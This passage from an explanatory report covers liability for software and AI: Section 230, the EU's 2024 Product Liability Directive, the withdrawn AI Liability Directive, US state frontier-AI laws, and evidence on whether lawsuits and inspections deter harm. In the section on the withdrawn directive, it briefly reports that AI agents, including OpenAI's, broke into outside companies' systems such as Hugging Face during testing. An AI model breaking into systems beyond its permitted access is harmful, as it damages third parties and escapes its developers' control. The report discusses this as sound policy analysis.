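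But Section 230 does not protect every design choice. In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), another appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed users' speed, after three young men died in a high-speed crash. The parents' complaint was about Snap's own design, not another user's post. AI companies may get less protection from Section 230 than social networks do, because a chatbot composes its answers rather than just passing on what a user wrote.

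### Europe's Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853, 2024) replaces a 1985 law that left the status of software unclear. It defines software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Anyone who develops software commercially, or sells it under their own name, counts as its manufacturer, and so does the provider of an AI system. Liability is strict, so victims must prove the defect and the harm it caused, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

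Information still does not count as a product, so the directive would not cover an e-book about mushrooms. It would probably cover an app that identifies mushrooms from photographs, because the app is software and not just text. Courts will have to decide whether it covers a chatbot that answers questions about mushrooms.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer can't avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. A company that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Cybersecurity counts as part of safety, and a company can't reduce what it owes a victim by blaming the hacker who exploited a weakness.

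The rules on updates are probably the biggest change for software companies. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from an update under their control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can send it updates. The directive does not require anyone to provide updates, but a company that fails to fix a security hole may have to pay for any resulting injuries. If a customer carelessly ignores an update that would have prevented the harm, a court can reduce or refuse compensation.

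The directive covers only some kinds of loss, and only people can claim, not companies.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury | Yes, including medically recognised psychological harm |
| Damage to property | Yes, except to the defective product itself or to property used only for work |
| Lost or corrupted data | Yes, unless the owner uses the data for work |
| Purely financial loss | No |
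| Privacy violations and discrimination | No, although victims may have claims under other laws |

The new rules make small property claims easier by dropping the old €500 deduction (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Someone who loses family photographs can claim the cost of recovering them, but gets nothing if a free backup exists, because recovery then costs nothing.

The directive excludes financial loss, which matters a great deal for AI agents that handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned customers in October that they would bear the losses if they gave an AI agent their login details. The directive would not help these customers recover the money from the company that sold the agent. It also does little about most of the worries engineers raised in Widder and colleagues' survey, such as military use and privacy.

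### Proving a claim and sharing the bill

Victims rarely have access to a company's code or test records. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the harm. Once a defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the harm if such defects typically cause harm of that kind.

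Another rule helps claimants in cases involving complex technology such as machine learning. If a claimant still faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or the causal link after the company has disclosed its evidence, the claimant only has to show that the defect or the link is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works or why it is hard to understand. The company can still try to rebut any of these presumptions.

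Companies also keep a defence that weakens liability without fault. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. An AI company might argue that no known test would have revealed a model's dangerous behaviour. The claimant could reply that the company chose to sell a product capable of unexpected behaviour. It is not obvious which argument should win, and the answer could decide many of the most important AI cases.

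The directive also addresses the supply-chain problem that Widder and Nafus found, in which each engineer expected somebody else to deal with the harm. If a company builds a faulty component into its product, the victim can claim full compensation from either that company or the component's manufacturer. The two can then dispute who should bear the cost. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. Neither a contract nor a national law can limit what a company owes the victim.

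The directive exempts volunteers from liability for developing free and open-source software outside a commercial activity or posting it in a public repository. But a company that builds their code into a commercial product is liable for any defects in that code. Since the company cannot make anyone else pay for those defects, it has a reason to check code it did not write. The exemption ends when someone supplies the software for a price, or in exchange for personal data used for more than improving the software's security or compatibility.

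Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and whom to sue. They normally lose their rights ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

### Which countries are late?

The EU's Product Liability Directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished. Twelve countries had prepared drafts, and seven, including France and Ireland, had taken preliminary steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

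Germany has since passed its law, which the Bundestag approved on 8 October and the government published on 27 October. Austria will almost certainly be late. Januschewsky reports that consultation on its draft ended on 12 November and that the government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. Northern Ireland also has to implement the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, although it is no longer in the EU.

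A delay could harm victims, because a person generally cannot rely on a directive alone to sue a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. If that fails, the victim may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay, but this requires a second, probably harder lawsuit.

The national laws will also differ. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) found in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* that most of the countries they examined planned to keep the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Finland's draft left it out. The directive also lets small software companies agree with a business customer that the customer will not try to recover damages from them, but the German and Slovak drafts omitted this rule. Germany considered it unnecessary because its contract law already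 allows such agreements. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden proposed a less demanding test than "excessive difficulties" for easing the burden of proof, and that courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

Even where the law is in place, nobody knows how strictly judges will apply it to everyday bugs. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Nicolas (2026) expects the first court decisions to clarify when a software error entitles someone to compensation.

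### Why victims rarely sue the engineer

An engineer whose carelessness injures somebody can be personally liable. The employer is usually liable too for what its staff do on the job, so the victim can choose whom to sue. The employer is nearly always the better choice, because it has more money and usually has insurance, while an engineer may have little with which to pay damages. Suing the employer also avoids having to identify which of several hundred engineers introduced a bug. In a product liability case, the question of which engineer was at fault may not arise, since the claim concerns the product and is brought against the companies that made or sold it.

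An employer that pays for the harm could in theory try to recover the money from the engineer, but it seldom has much to gain, and the law may prevent it. California requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct result of doing their jobs. German labour courts generally protect an employee who was only slightly careless, and divide the loss when the carelessness was more serious. An employee who acted with gross negligence may have to pay most or all of the loss.

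The European directive imposes liability on businesses in the supply chain, so an employed engineer isn't a realistic target there either. A self-employed engineer has much more to worry about, because somebody who sells an app alone is its manufacturer and has no employer to pay the damages. One example is Januschewsky, who runs a small business in Austria and planned to start testing an app called RockerMail with outside users in December. Januschewsky argues that the directive may affect such people more than any rule written specifically for AI.

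Employees lose much of this protection when they act outside their jobs, for example by looking up a former partner's data. Prosecutors can also charge individuals, as they did the operator of Uber's test car. But a lawsuit over a defect in an ordinary product usually affects employed engineers only through their employer's response.

### A faulty update to an insulin pump

Suppose a company sends an overnight update to its insulin pumps, and a bug in the update makes one stop. The patient wakes up seriously ill, spends a week in hospital and misses two months of work. One engineer wrote the faulty code, and a colleague approved it.

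In the United States, the patient could sue the company for negligence and strict product liability. The economic loss rule would not bar these claims because the patient suffered a physical injury, and a court would probably refuse to enforce a licence term that limited damages for that injury. The software is part of a physical pump, so the company would struggle to argue that there was no product. Section 230 would not protect the company because it wrote the update itself.

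Under a rule specific to medical devices, the claim could still fail, depending on how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed the pump. The FDA puts the riskiest devices through a demanding review called premarket approval. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Supreme Court held that this approval blocks state-law claims that would impose requirements different from the FDA's. The patient could still sue if the company had broken a federal requirement that matched a duty under state law. Many other devices reach the market through an easier process, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is similar to one already on sale. Patients injured by those devices can usually sue.

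If the company put the pump on the market after 8 December 2026, in an EU country that has implemented the directive, it cannot escape liability by saying that the pump worked when it left the factory, because its own update caused the failure. If the patient shows that the pump stopped during ordinary use and that this caused the illness, the court would probably treat the stoppage as an obvious malfunction and presume a defect. The European Parliament and Council also point out that people can expect especially high safety from life-sustaining medical devices.

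The patient could claim medical costs, lost earnings and, if national law allows it, compensation for pain and suffering. The directive would not cover the price of the pump, though the patient might recover that under the contract of sale. If the update had also leaked the patient's health records, any claim for the leak would have to rely on data protection law.

If the company sold the pump in 2025, the old directive normally applies, even to an update sent in 2027. The patient could argue that the update changed the pump so much that it became a new product. To succeed, the patient would have to show that the update changed the pump's original performance, purpose or type in a way the company had not foreseen in its risk assessment, and that it created a new hazard or increased an existing one. A routine update would probably not qualify, so many devices will remain under the old rules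 for years.

In both the United States and Europe, the patient has little reason to sue the engineer who wrote the code or the colleague who approved it. If the engineer had warned a manager about the bug, the warning would help the patient more in an American negligence case than in the European case, where the patient does not need to prove that anyone knew about the bug.

The victim would have had a much weaker claim if the bug had caused only financial loss. If a faulty update made a budgeting app send a user's rent to the wrong account, the American user would have to overcome the licence and probably the economic loss rule. The European user could not claim under the directive, which does not cover purely financial loss, and would have to rely on contract law or other national rules.

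### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, published in September 2022, would have made it easier to bring some claims under national law in which the victim must show that somebody was at fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Product Liability Directive does not cover discrimination, but these rules might have helped a job applicant whom a hiring algorithm had unfairly rejected.

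The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop its proposed AI Liability Directive and formally withdrew it on 6 October, according to Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026), in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*. It was trying to simplify EU law and make European businesses more competitive. Judges now have to decide case by case, under national law, how to divide responsibility between those who design AI systems and those who use them, as LeMagIT's *Devant le juge, qui est responsable des erreurs de l’IA ?* describes.

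The issue returned to the European Parliament on 22 October 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems during testing. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split among the parties that support the Commission's president. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted AI companies to have to pay for damage, just as the maker of a phone charger does when it blows up in somebody's home. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act and needed less regulation.

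The Product Liability Directive will already make companies pay if a defective AI system injures somebody or damages their home, which weakens the comparison with a phone charger. Van Sparrentak's argument for a law that covers AI testing and development is stronger. The directive applies to products that companies have put on the market or into service, which may exclude a model in internal tests. It also compensates only people, so it would not have helped Hugging Face, a company, when OpenAI's agents broke into it, even if the agents had been on sale.

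Kokalari's reply does not deal with this gap. The AI Act lets regulators demand information and impose fines, but fines do not compensate victims. The Act may still prevent harm, and there is a reasonable case for seeing how well it works before adding another law. According to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models only on 2 August 2026 (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). It has since asked several companies about their safety practices, but Axel Voss, a member of the Parliament, has criticised the enforcement as too weak.

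Some calls for liability come from the industry. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Such a framework could be stricter than existing law if it adds to ordinary claims, or more lenient if it replaces them.

### State laws for AI developers

Three American states have passed laws to prevent disasters by requiring AI developers to plan for them and report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, an amount only the most powerful models reach. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within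 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

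Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and imposes similar duties. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An outside auditor could notice a company not following its own framework, which a regulator reading only the company's reports might miss.

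The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that meets the $500 million threshold. Such a company may worry more about the publicity. A published framework could also help someone suing it for negligence, because their lawyer could compare what the company promised with what it did.

These duties fall on firms, not individual engineers. The company faces the fine for an unreported incident, even if one engineer decided not to report it. The laws also apply to very few employers, and none of these laws would cover the company that made the insulin pump. At the companies they do cover, engineers may mainly notice new procedures for testing models, recording incidents and deciding whom to tell.

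## Does the threat of lawsuits make products safer?

Economists expect liability to make products safer because a company will take a precaution that costs less than the damages it expects to avoid, even if the precaution only reduces the risk. Suppose a fault has a 5% chance of causing $20 million of harm, and a $400,000 fix would cut that chance to 1%. The expected harm would fall from $1 million to $200,000, so the fix is worth $800,000, twice what it costs.

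How much of that the company saves depends on who pays for the harm.

| Who pays for the harm | What the company saves by fixing the fault | Does it spend the $400,000? |
|---|---|---|
| The company pays for all of it | $800,000 | Yes |
| Victims recover damages in one case in four | $200,000 | No |
| Victims always win, but the company has only $5 million to lose | $200,000 | No |
| Victims recover in one case in four, from a company with $5 million | $50,000 | No |
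| An insurer pays, and charges less after the fix | $800,000 | Yes |
| An insurer pays, and charges the same either way | Nothing | No |

The fix prevents the same amount of harm in every row. If victims win only one case in four, courts could restore the full $800,000 saving by awarding four times the harm. But larger awards make no difference to a company with $5 million, which goes bankrupt whether it owes $20 million or $80 million. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It is a standard argument for safety rules that apply before anyone gets hurt, and for requiring companies to hold insurance.

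The table assumes strict liability. Under negligence, a company that had made the fix could argue that it took reasonable care and owed nothing, even if the remaining 1% risk led to harm. The fix would then save the full $1 million in expected damages, which is a stronger incentive. But if victims recover in only one case in four, the saving falls to $250,000 and the company still would not fix the fault.

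Insurance can preserve or destroy this incentive. An insurer that covers the whole loss has to charge at least the expected payout, which is $1 million before the fix and $200,000 after it. If the insurer checks for the fix and cuts the premium, the company has as much reason to make it as before. If the insurer can't tell careful customers from careless ones, the company gains nothing by being careful. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the cost. Insurers limit it by making customers pay the first part of any loss. The company with $5 million also has little reason to buy full cover voluntarily, because its own expected loss without insurance is only $250,000 (5% of $5 million).

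The theory assumes that managers know roughly how likely a fault is to hurt someone and what a court would do about it. Researchers have mostly tested it by checking whether injuries rise or fall when the law changes, rather than by studying managers.

### The evidence across different kinds of harm

In *Does Tort Deter?*, van Rooij and Brownlee (2021) brought together the existing reviews of this research. They found the evidence inconclusive for medical malpractice, car accidents, defective products, environmental damage and workplace injuries, and concluded that nobody knows whether liability deters.

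The evidence on whether liability prevents car accidents is inconclusive. Several US states, Quebec and New Zealand adopted no-fault insurance, which pays crash victims directly and reduces or removes the careless driver's liability. If liability makes people drive carefully, deaths should have risen. Six studies found that fatal accidents rose by 2% to 15%, and five found no effect. These results lean slightly towards deterrence, because if no-fault insurance made no difference, one would expect chance to produce some apparent falls as well as rises.

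The exception in van Rooij and Brownlee's review is the liability of company directors to their own shareholders. Seven studies found that companies took more risks when they had insured their directors against shareholder lawsuits. For example, they were more likely to overpay for other firms and to have to correct their published earnings. Directors who plan something risky also have more reason to buy insurance, so the insurance may not have caused all the risk-taking. Insurers charged riskier companies more, but it isn't clear that higher premiums made directors more careful. Researchers who interviewed people in the industry concluded that insurers did not monitor what the companies did.

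The conclusion about defective products, the field closest to software, is weakly supported because it comes from a 1992 review that covered only two studies of product liability. Most of the research also examines what happens when a legislature reduces liability. Europe is now increasing liability for software, and people may not respond equally to increases and reductions.

Van Rooij and Brownlee think low odds of having to pay may explain some of the weak results. Criminologists have found that the chance of punishment matters more than its severity, and some estimate that punishment starts to deter only when the chance reaches 25% to 40%. In medicine, only 2–3% of people injured by negligent errors file a claim, and only about half of those who file receive any money.

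A laboratory experiment supports the same conclusion. Students played a game in which they could cooperate for everyone's benefit or exploit the others, and harmed players could sometimes claim damages. Damages equal to the harm did not stop cooperation from breaking down unless a claim was likely enough or the experimenters tripled the award.

### Doctors and limits on damages

Medicine has been studied far more than any other field, because many US states have changed their malpractice laws at different times. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether doctors and hospitals that face a higher risk of lawsuits provide better care.

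| What the researchers measured | Studies that found no association | Studies that found some association |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of births, such as injuries | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths among other patients | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as safety indicators and patient satisfaction | 7 | 5 |

Some studies appear in more than one row. Mello and colleagues conclude that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. The studies that did find an association often found it in only some of their analyses.

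A count like this gives precise and imprecise studies equal weight. A study that could detect only changes of 30% or more in deaths would report "no association" if the true change were 10%. In *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial in the same issue of the medical journal JAMA, Sage and Underhill (2020) call the review's answer convincing but identify a more serious problem. In 21 of the 37 studies, the measure of legal risk included the number of claims, their cost or the price of insurance. If lawsuits make hospitals safer, but unsafe hospitals attract more lawsuits, the two effects could cancel out and leave no visible association.

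Another possibility is that everyone in these studies faced enough risk of being sued to be careful. Saks and Landsman (2022), in *Does Malpractice Liability Promote Patient Safety?*, argue that above some threshold all levels of liability may produce much the same behaviour. Suppose a doctor takes every reasonable precaution once a lawsuit seems possible. Cutting the maximum award from $1 million to $250,000 would not change the doctor's behaviour, but the doctor might still take less care if nobody could sue. A study that compares high risk with moderate risk would therefore find no effect, even if removing liability altogether would have one.

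A better test would compare ordinary liability with none, and the US military comes close to providing one. Active-duty patients treated on military bases cannot sue their doctors for malpractice. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) describes two studies of this immunity by the economists Frakes and Gruber. Doctors carried out fewer diagnostic procedures on patients who could not sue, and spending on hospital stays was lower. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that birth outcomes differed. This weakens the threshold argument but doesn't refute it. The same doctors may also treat patients who can sue, and may keep the same habits with everyone. The armed forces also have their own ways of disciplining careless doctors.

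The best-known evidence on the other side comes from *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022). Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas all capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. Zabinski and Black compared the change in patient safety in these states with the change in states that adopted no cap, a method called difference-in-differences. To take invented numbers, suppose avoidable injuries rose from 20 to 23 per 1,000 patients in the states with new caps and from 20 to 21 elsewhere. The estimated effect of the caps would be 2 more injuries per 1,000 patients.

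Zabinski and Black found that certain non-fatal injuries increased in the states with caps. In an earlier draft they put the rise at 10% to 15% for a broad range of avoidable injuries, according to Nora Freeman Engstrom's 2015 review in Jotwell, an online law journal. Deaths did not rise. "Hospitals make more mistakes, but they're not bad enough to kill you," Black told Relias Media, a publisher of healthcare news. The decline in safety was also gradual. Together these findings could explain why other researchers missed the decline, since many counted deaths or looked only at the period immediately after a reform.

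The group includes only five states, so something else that happened in them could have produced the pattern. The injury counts also come from hospital billing records, which miss many injuries. Black acknowledges that doctors may become more willing to attempt risky procedures after a cap, which could increase injuries without anyone becoming careless.

Safety declined both for errors that often lead to lawsuits, such as leaving an object inside a patient, and for errors that rarely do, such as some infections. Black and Zabinski think standards of care slipped generally, but a change unrelated to lawsuits could also have affected both kinds of error.

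Courtemanche and Garuccio put this study in context by reviewing more than 100 pieces of evidence on malpractice reform. They conclude that caps on damages for pain and suffering reduced the amount of care and total spending without generally making patients worse off. Among the better-designed studies of how these caps affected care other than childbirth, two found improvements, two (including Zabinski and Black's) found more harm, and the others found no clear change. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded the review, and hospitals benefit from limits on liability, which is a reason to check the conclusions. However, the individual results are public, and the two economists say the views are their own.

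Summaries of this literature need checking. Van Rooij and Brownlee report that a 2008 study by Currie and MacLeod found fewer preventable complications in childbirth after caps on damages, while Courtemanche and Garuccio report that the same study found more.

Caps on awards probably do not cause many extra deaths, but they may well lead to more of the less serious injuries. This effect is fairly weak for a change worth so much money to hospitals and insurers. Other parts of the law may matter more than the size of awards. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality*, studied states that changed the standard courts use to decide whether a doctor was negligent. They found signs that care improved when the standard became more demanding, but no sign that it got worse after caps. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, the improvement came in areas where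 care had been poor. A doctor can follow a clear standard without estimating the chance of a lawsuit.

### Companies that make medical devices

A doctor's malpractice premium seldom depends on that doctor's own claims record. Device makers are more like software companies than doctors are, since they sell the same design to thousands of people and have lawyers to tell them what a defect could cost.

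In *Responses to Liability Immunization*, Gentry and McMichael (2020) examined which medical devices companies brought to market after the 2008 ruling in Riegel v. Medtronic, which shielded devices with premarket approval from many lawsuits. Approvals in high-risk categories increased relative to those in low-risk ones, which suggests that liability had influenced which products companies brought to market. Doctors also changed how they used devices, which fits the idea that the ruling had shifted some of the legal risk onto them.

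This is good evidence that companies pay attention to liability, but it measures approvals rather than injuries. The new devices may have harmed some patients whom the threat of a lawsuit would have protected, and may have saved others who would otherwise have gone without them. Demand or technology could also have changed differently in the two groups after 2008.

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied how companies respond to being sued. They followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020, 16 of which faced a total of 215,483 cases, grouped into 37 mass lawsuits. Firms applied to sell something new in an affected product category in about 37% of years without litigation. During litigation the rate dropped by about 40%, to roughly 22%. A typical mass lawsuit lasted seven years, and applications recovered by about the second year after it ended.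 Applications from competitors in the same category fell about half as much, and applications in other categories did not fall.

The devices that did appear during and after a lawsuit seem to have been safer. They attracted fewer reports of injury and death, and such reports made up a smaller share of all reported problems. Firms were also more likely to patent safety inventions while a lawsuit was under way.

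Galasso and Luo had no data on how many people used each device, so fewer injuries could just mean fewer users. They also point out that doctors may have avoided using devices from these categories on their sickest patients. In addition, lawyers sue over products that have gone unusually badly, so the next product would probably look better even if nobody had sued.

The same researchers found that lawsuits depend heavily on what the public can see. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let the makers of certain devices report problems to an unpublished database, which eventually held 5.8 million reports. Reports in the public database made lawsuits more likely, but those in the hidden one did not, because lawyers could not use them to find cases. A company with many hidden reports was therefore in much the same position as the company in the table whose victims usually recover nothing.

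### Owners and pilots of small aircraft

Liability can also affect the people who use a product. In 1994 Congress ended most claims against the makers of small planes once a plane was 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used this cut-off as a natural experiment. A maker can do little to change the design of a plane it sold 18 years earlier, so any sudden change in accidents at that age should come from owners and pilots.

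Accidents in older planes became about 13.6% less likely when the makers' liability ended, according to Tabarrok's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013). Owners flew these planes less, and less often at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

An earlier version, Helland and Tabarrok (2008), explains the result with a model in which maker and user split the cost of an accident. Suppose an accident costs $1 million, the maker pays 70% and the user bears the rest. A precaution that reduces the chance of an accident by one percentage point is worth $10,000, but it saves the maker only $7,000 and the user only $3,000. If the precaution costs $8,000, neither will take it. Increasing the maker's share strengthens the maker's incentive but weakens the user's. Courts can reduce the problem by cutting compensation for careless victims,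 as Europe's new directive allows when someone ignores a safety update.

It is surprising that the right to sue would affect pilots so much, since a pilot who crashes may die. Part of the reduction in accidents came from less flying, which is a loss to people who wanted to fly. The study's main limitation is that it cannot show whether liability leads companies to design safer planes, because Helland and Tabarrok isolated the users' response by choosing planes whose design the maker could no longer change. Ending liability for new planes might make pilots more careful and manufacturers less careful, so accidents could rise or fall overall.

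### What lawsuits cost

Even if liability prevents some injuries, it may also lead people to protect themselves from lawsuits in ways that make no one safer. Doctors call this defensive medicine. *Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error* (2026) describes a survey of 282 doctors who had recently faced claims, in which 36.2% said they now ordered more tests and 21.6% said they avoided certain patients. Some of the extra tests may have been useful, but the military studies suggest that a good part of the testing is defensive, because doctors tested less when patients could not sue and birth outcomes looked no different.

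Van Rooij and Brownlee describe a study in which doctors in Texas knew less about the law than doctors in Denmark, but feared liability more and practised more defensively. A software company that misunderstands its legal position might similarly add more warnings and consent screens, which protect it in theory, without changing the underlying design.

Liability law can also delay the safety improvements it is supposed to encourage. Lawyers advise device makers to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because a safer design could help show that the original was defective. Galasso and Luo think this is one reason for the drop in new products. Applications fell soon after a lawsuit began and stayed low until it ended, however long it took. If firms had only needed time to develop something safer, some would probably have finished during the longest cases.

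Cessna and Beech stopped making small planes because they worried about liability, and started again soon after Congress limited it. Lawsuits over jaw implants did more lasting damage. When a company that made the implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied one of the materials. Large suppliers then withdrew from the market, where they earned little compared with what a lawsuit could cost them, and innovation fell across several kinds of permanent implant.

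But there is no good evidence that product liability discourages innovation in general. Galasso and Luo mention two earlier studies in which higher liability risk went together with more research and patenting before any lawsuit began. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to invent ways of preventing them. The slowdown during a lawsuit is also partly the punishment that makes the threat of lawsuits credible to other companies.

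Concealment may be the most serious harm from liability, because an organisation can't learn from mistakes that its staff hide. Hyman and Silver, in *The Poor State of Health Care Quality in the U.S.*, call it conventional wisdom that malpractice suits encourage doctors and hospitals to cover up errors. This is plausible but hard to test, since a successful cover-up leaves no record to count. Lawsuits can also expose mistakes, because they force companies to hand over internal documents that can show the public what went wrong.

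Sage and Underhill add that fear of being sued may displace better motives. Most doctors already want to help their patients and do their work well, and many experience a malpractice claim as something close to a criminal accusation. If the same is true of engineers, badly designed liability could undo some of what an ethics course achieves. Sage and Underhill would rather hold hospitals responsible than individual doctors, partly because researchers have traced most medical errors to the way hospitals organise care. Some hospitals now tell patients promptly about an error, offer compensation and use what they learn to prevent it happening again. That would be harder if each doctor were defending a separate lawsuit.

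### How far this applies to software

Van Rooij and Brownlee's review does not cover software, and none of the studies above measured how liability affects the quality or security of code. The findings on medical devices are probably the most relevant, because some devices depend on software, and a programming fault that gives someone the wrong dose of insulin is a typical reason for a recall. They should apply best to software that can physically injure people, because American and European law give victims a strong claim for physical injury.

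They apply much less well to lost money, privacy violations and unfair decisions. American software licences and the economic loss rule block many claims for financial harm, and someone a hiring algorithm wrongly rejects may never find out. Device makers faced fewer lawsuits over problems recorded in the FDA's hidden database, where lawyers could not see them, and nobody files a public report when an algorithm turns down a good applicant. If legislators want liability to deter such harm, they may first have to make it visible.

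A device maker may need years to develop a new design and get it approved, while a software company can often send out a correction within days. The worry that a correction will look like an admission still applies, but Europe's rule on missing safety updates gives companies a reason to release one. This makes a long delay in improvements less likely for software than for implants. However, a lawsuit that takes seven years may outlast the product, and the managers who approved it may have left. People who expect to leave before the company has to pay have less reason to worry about a lawsuit.

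The judgment-proof problem could be worse for software than for most products. A single developer can distribute an app to a million people without owning a factory or anything else a court could seize. Very large companies can have the same problem if the possible harm exceeds what they could pay. Suppose an AI company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company stands to lose only $100 million on average, so it has no financial reason to spend $200 million to remove the risk.

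Compulsory insurance would help more if insurers checked how a company builds and tests its software. The insurers of company directors charged riskier companies more but did not monitor them. Insurers normally rely on customers having accidents at different times, but one faulty update can reach every copy of a program on the same day. This makes it hard to set a premium and harder to pay all the claims.

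Software companies also build on components that other people wrote, often for free. The DuPont case suggests that suppliers who earn little from a product will leave the market if they can be sued for everything that goes wrong with it. Europe's exemption for volunteers who write open-source software avoids much of this danger.

The aircraft result matters most for software that shares control with a person. Someone using a driver-assistance system can choose whether to pay attention, much as a pilot can choose whether to fly at night. Bank customers can do very little to prevent harm from their bank's faulty software, so making the bank or its supplier pay for that harm should not make them much more careless.

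Most of the discouraging evidence comes from studies of doctors, who may not know the law and whose insurance premiums rarely reflect their own mistakes. Liability for software falls mainly on companies, and the device makers' response to Riegel suggests that companies notice when their legal risk changes. But none of these researchers studied how that response affected the people who design the products. The closest evidence is the increase in safety patents during lawsuits, which suggests that some engineers were working on different problems because their employer was in court. When the lawsuits ended, the rate of safety patents returned to its earlier level.

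## What do court judgments, prosecutions and inspections change?

A law can stay the same for decades while officials apply it strictly, loosely or hardly at all. When Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to cheat on pollution tests, US law already banned it, yet the company sold cars with it for about seven years. Most of the research on malpractice compared legal rules, such as caps on damages, whereas research on enforcement examines what people do after an inspector visits, a regulator publicises a fine or a jury reaches a verdict.

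### Inspections

It is hard to tell from ordinary inspection records whether inspections work. Inspectors tend to visit workplaces where somebody has just complained or been hurt, and injuries often fall after an unusually bad period even without an inspection. California's workplace safety agency avoided this problem between 1996 and 2006 by randomly choosing some firms in dangerous industries for inspection.

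David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones in the same industries and regions. Levine told a congressional subcommittee that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and their cost by 26% (Levine 2012, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*). If both figures are right, the average cost per injury fell by about 18%, so inspections may have reduced serious injuries more than minor ones. The improvement lasted at least five years. The researchers found no loss of jobs or sales, although their estimate for sales was too imprecise to rule out a fall of 8%.

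The researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead of using the firms' own injury logs, because inspectors often order a firm to keep better logs, which can make injuries appear to rise even as the workplace gets safer.

In a review under the same title, the US Department of Labor rates the evidence as only moderate. The researchers did not know which other firms had been in the draw, so they had to pick the comparison firms themselves. A later study, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), supports their result. It examined a federal programme that allocated some inspections at random, and found that each of these inspections led to 9% fewer serious injuries over the next five years.

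Levine notes that firms may improve after an inspection because the inspector told them about a hazard or made them think harder about safety, and not only because they feared a fine. The two studies don't measure improvements that firms made because they expected a visit, so they may understate what inspections achieve.

### Publicity

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of workplaces a year. Suppose a factory can save $20,000 by leaving a machine unguarded, and faces a 1% chance of a $40,000 fine. The expected fine is $400, so a factory that considered only money would leave the machine unguarded.

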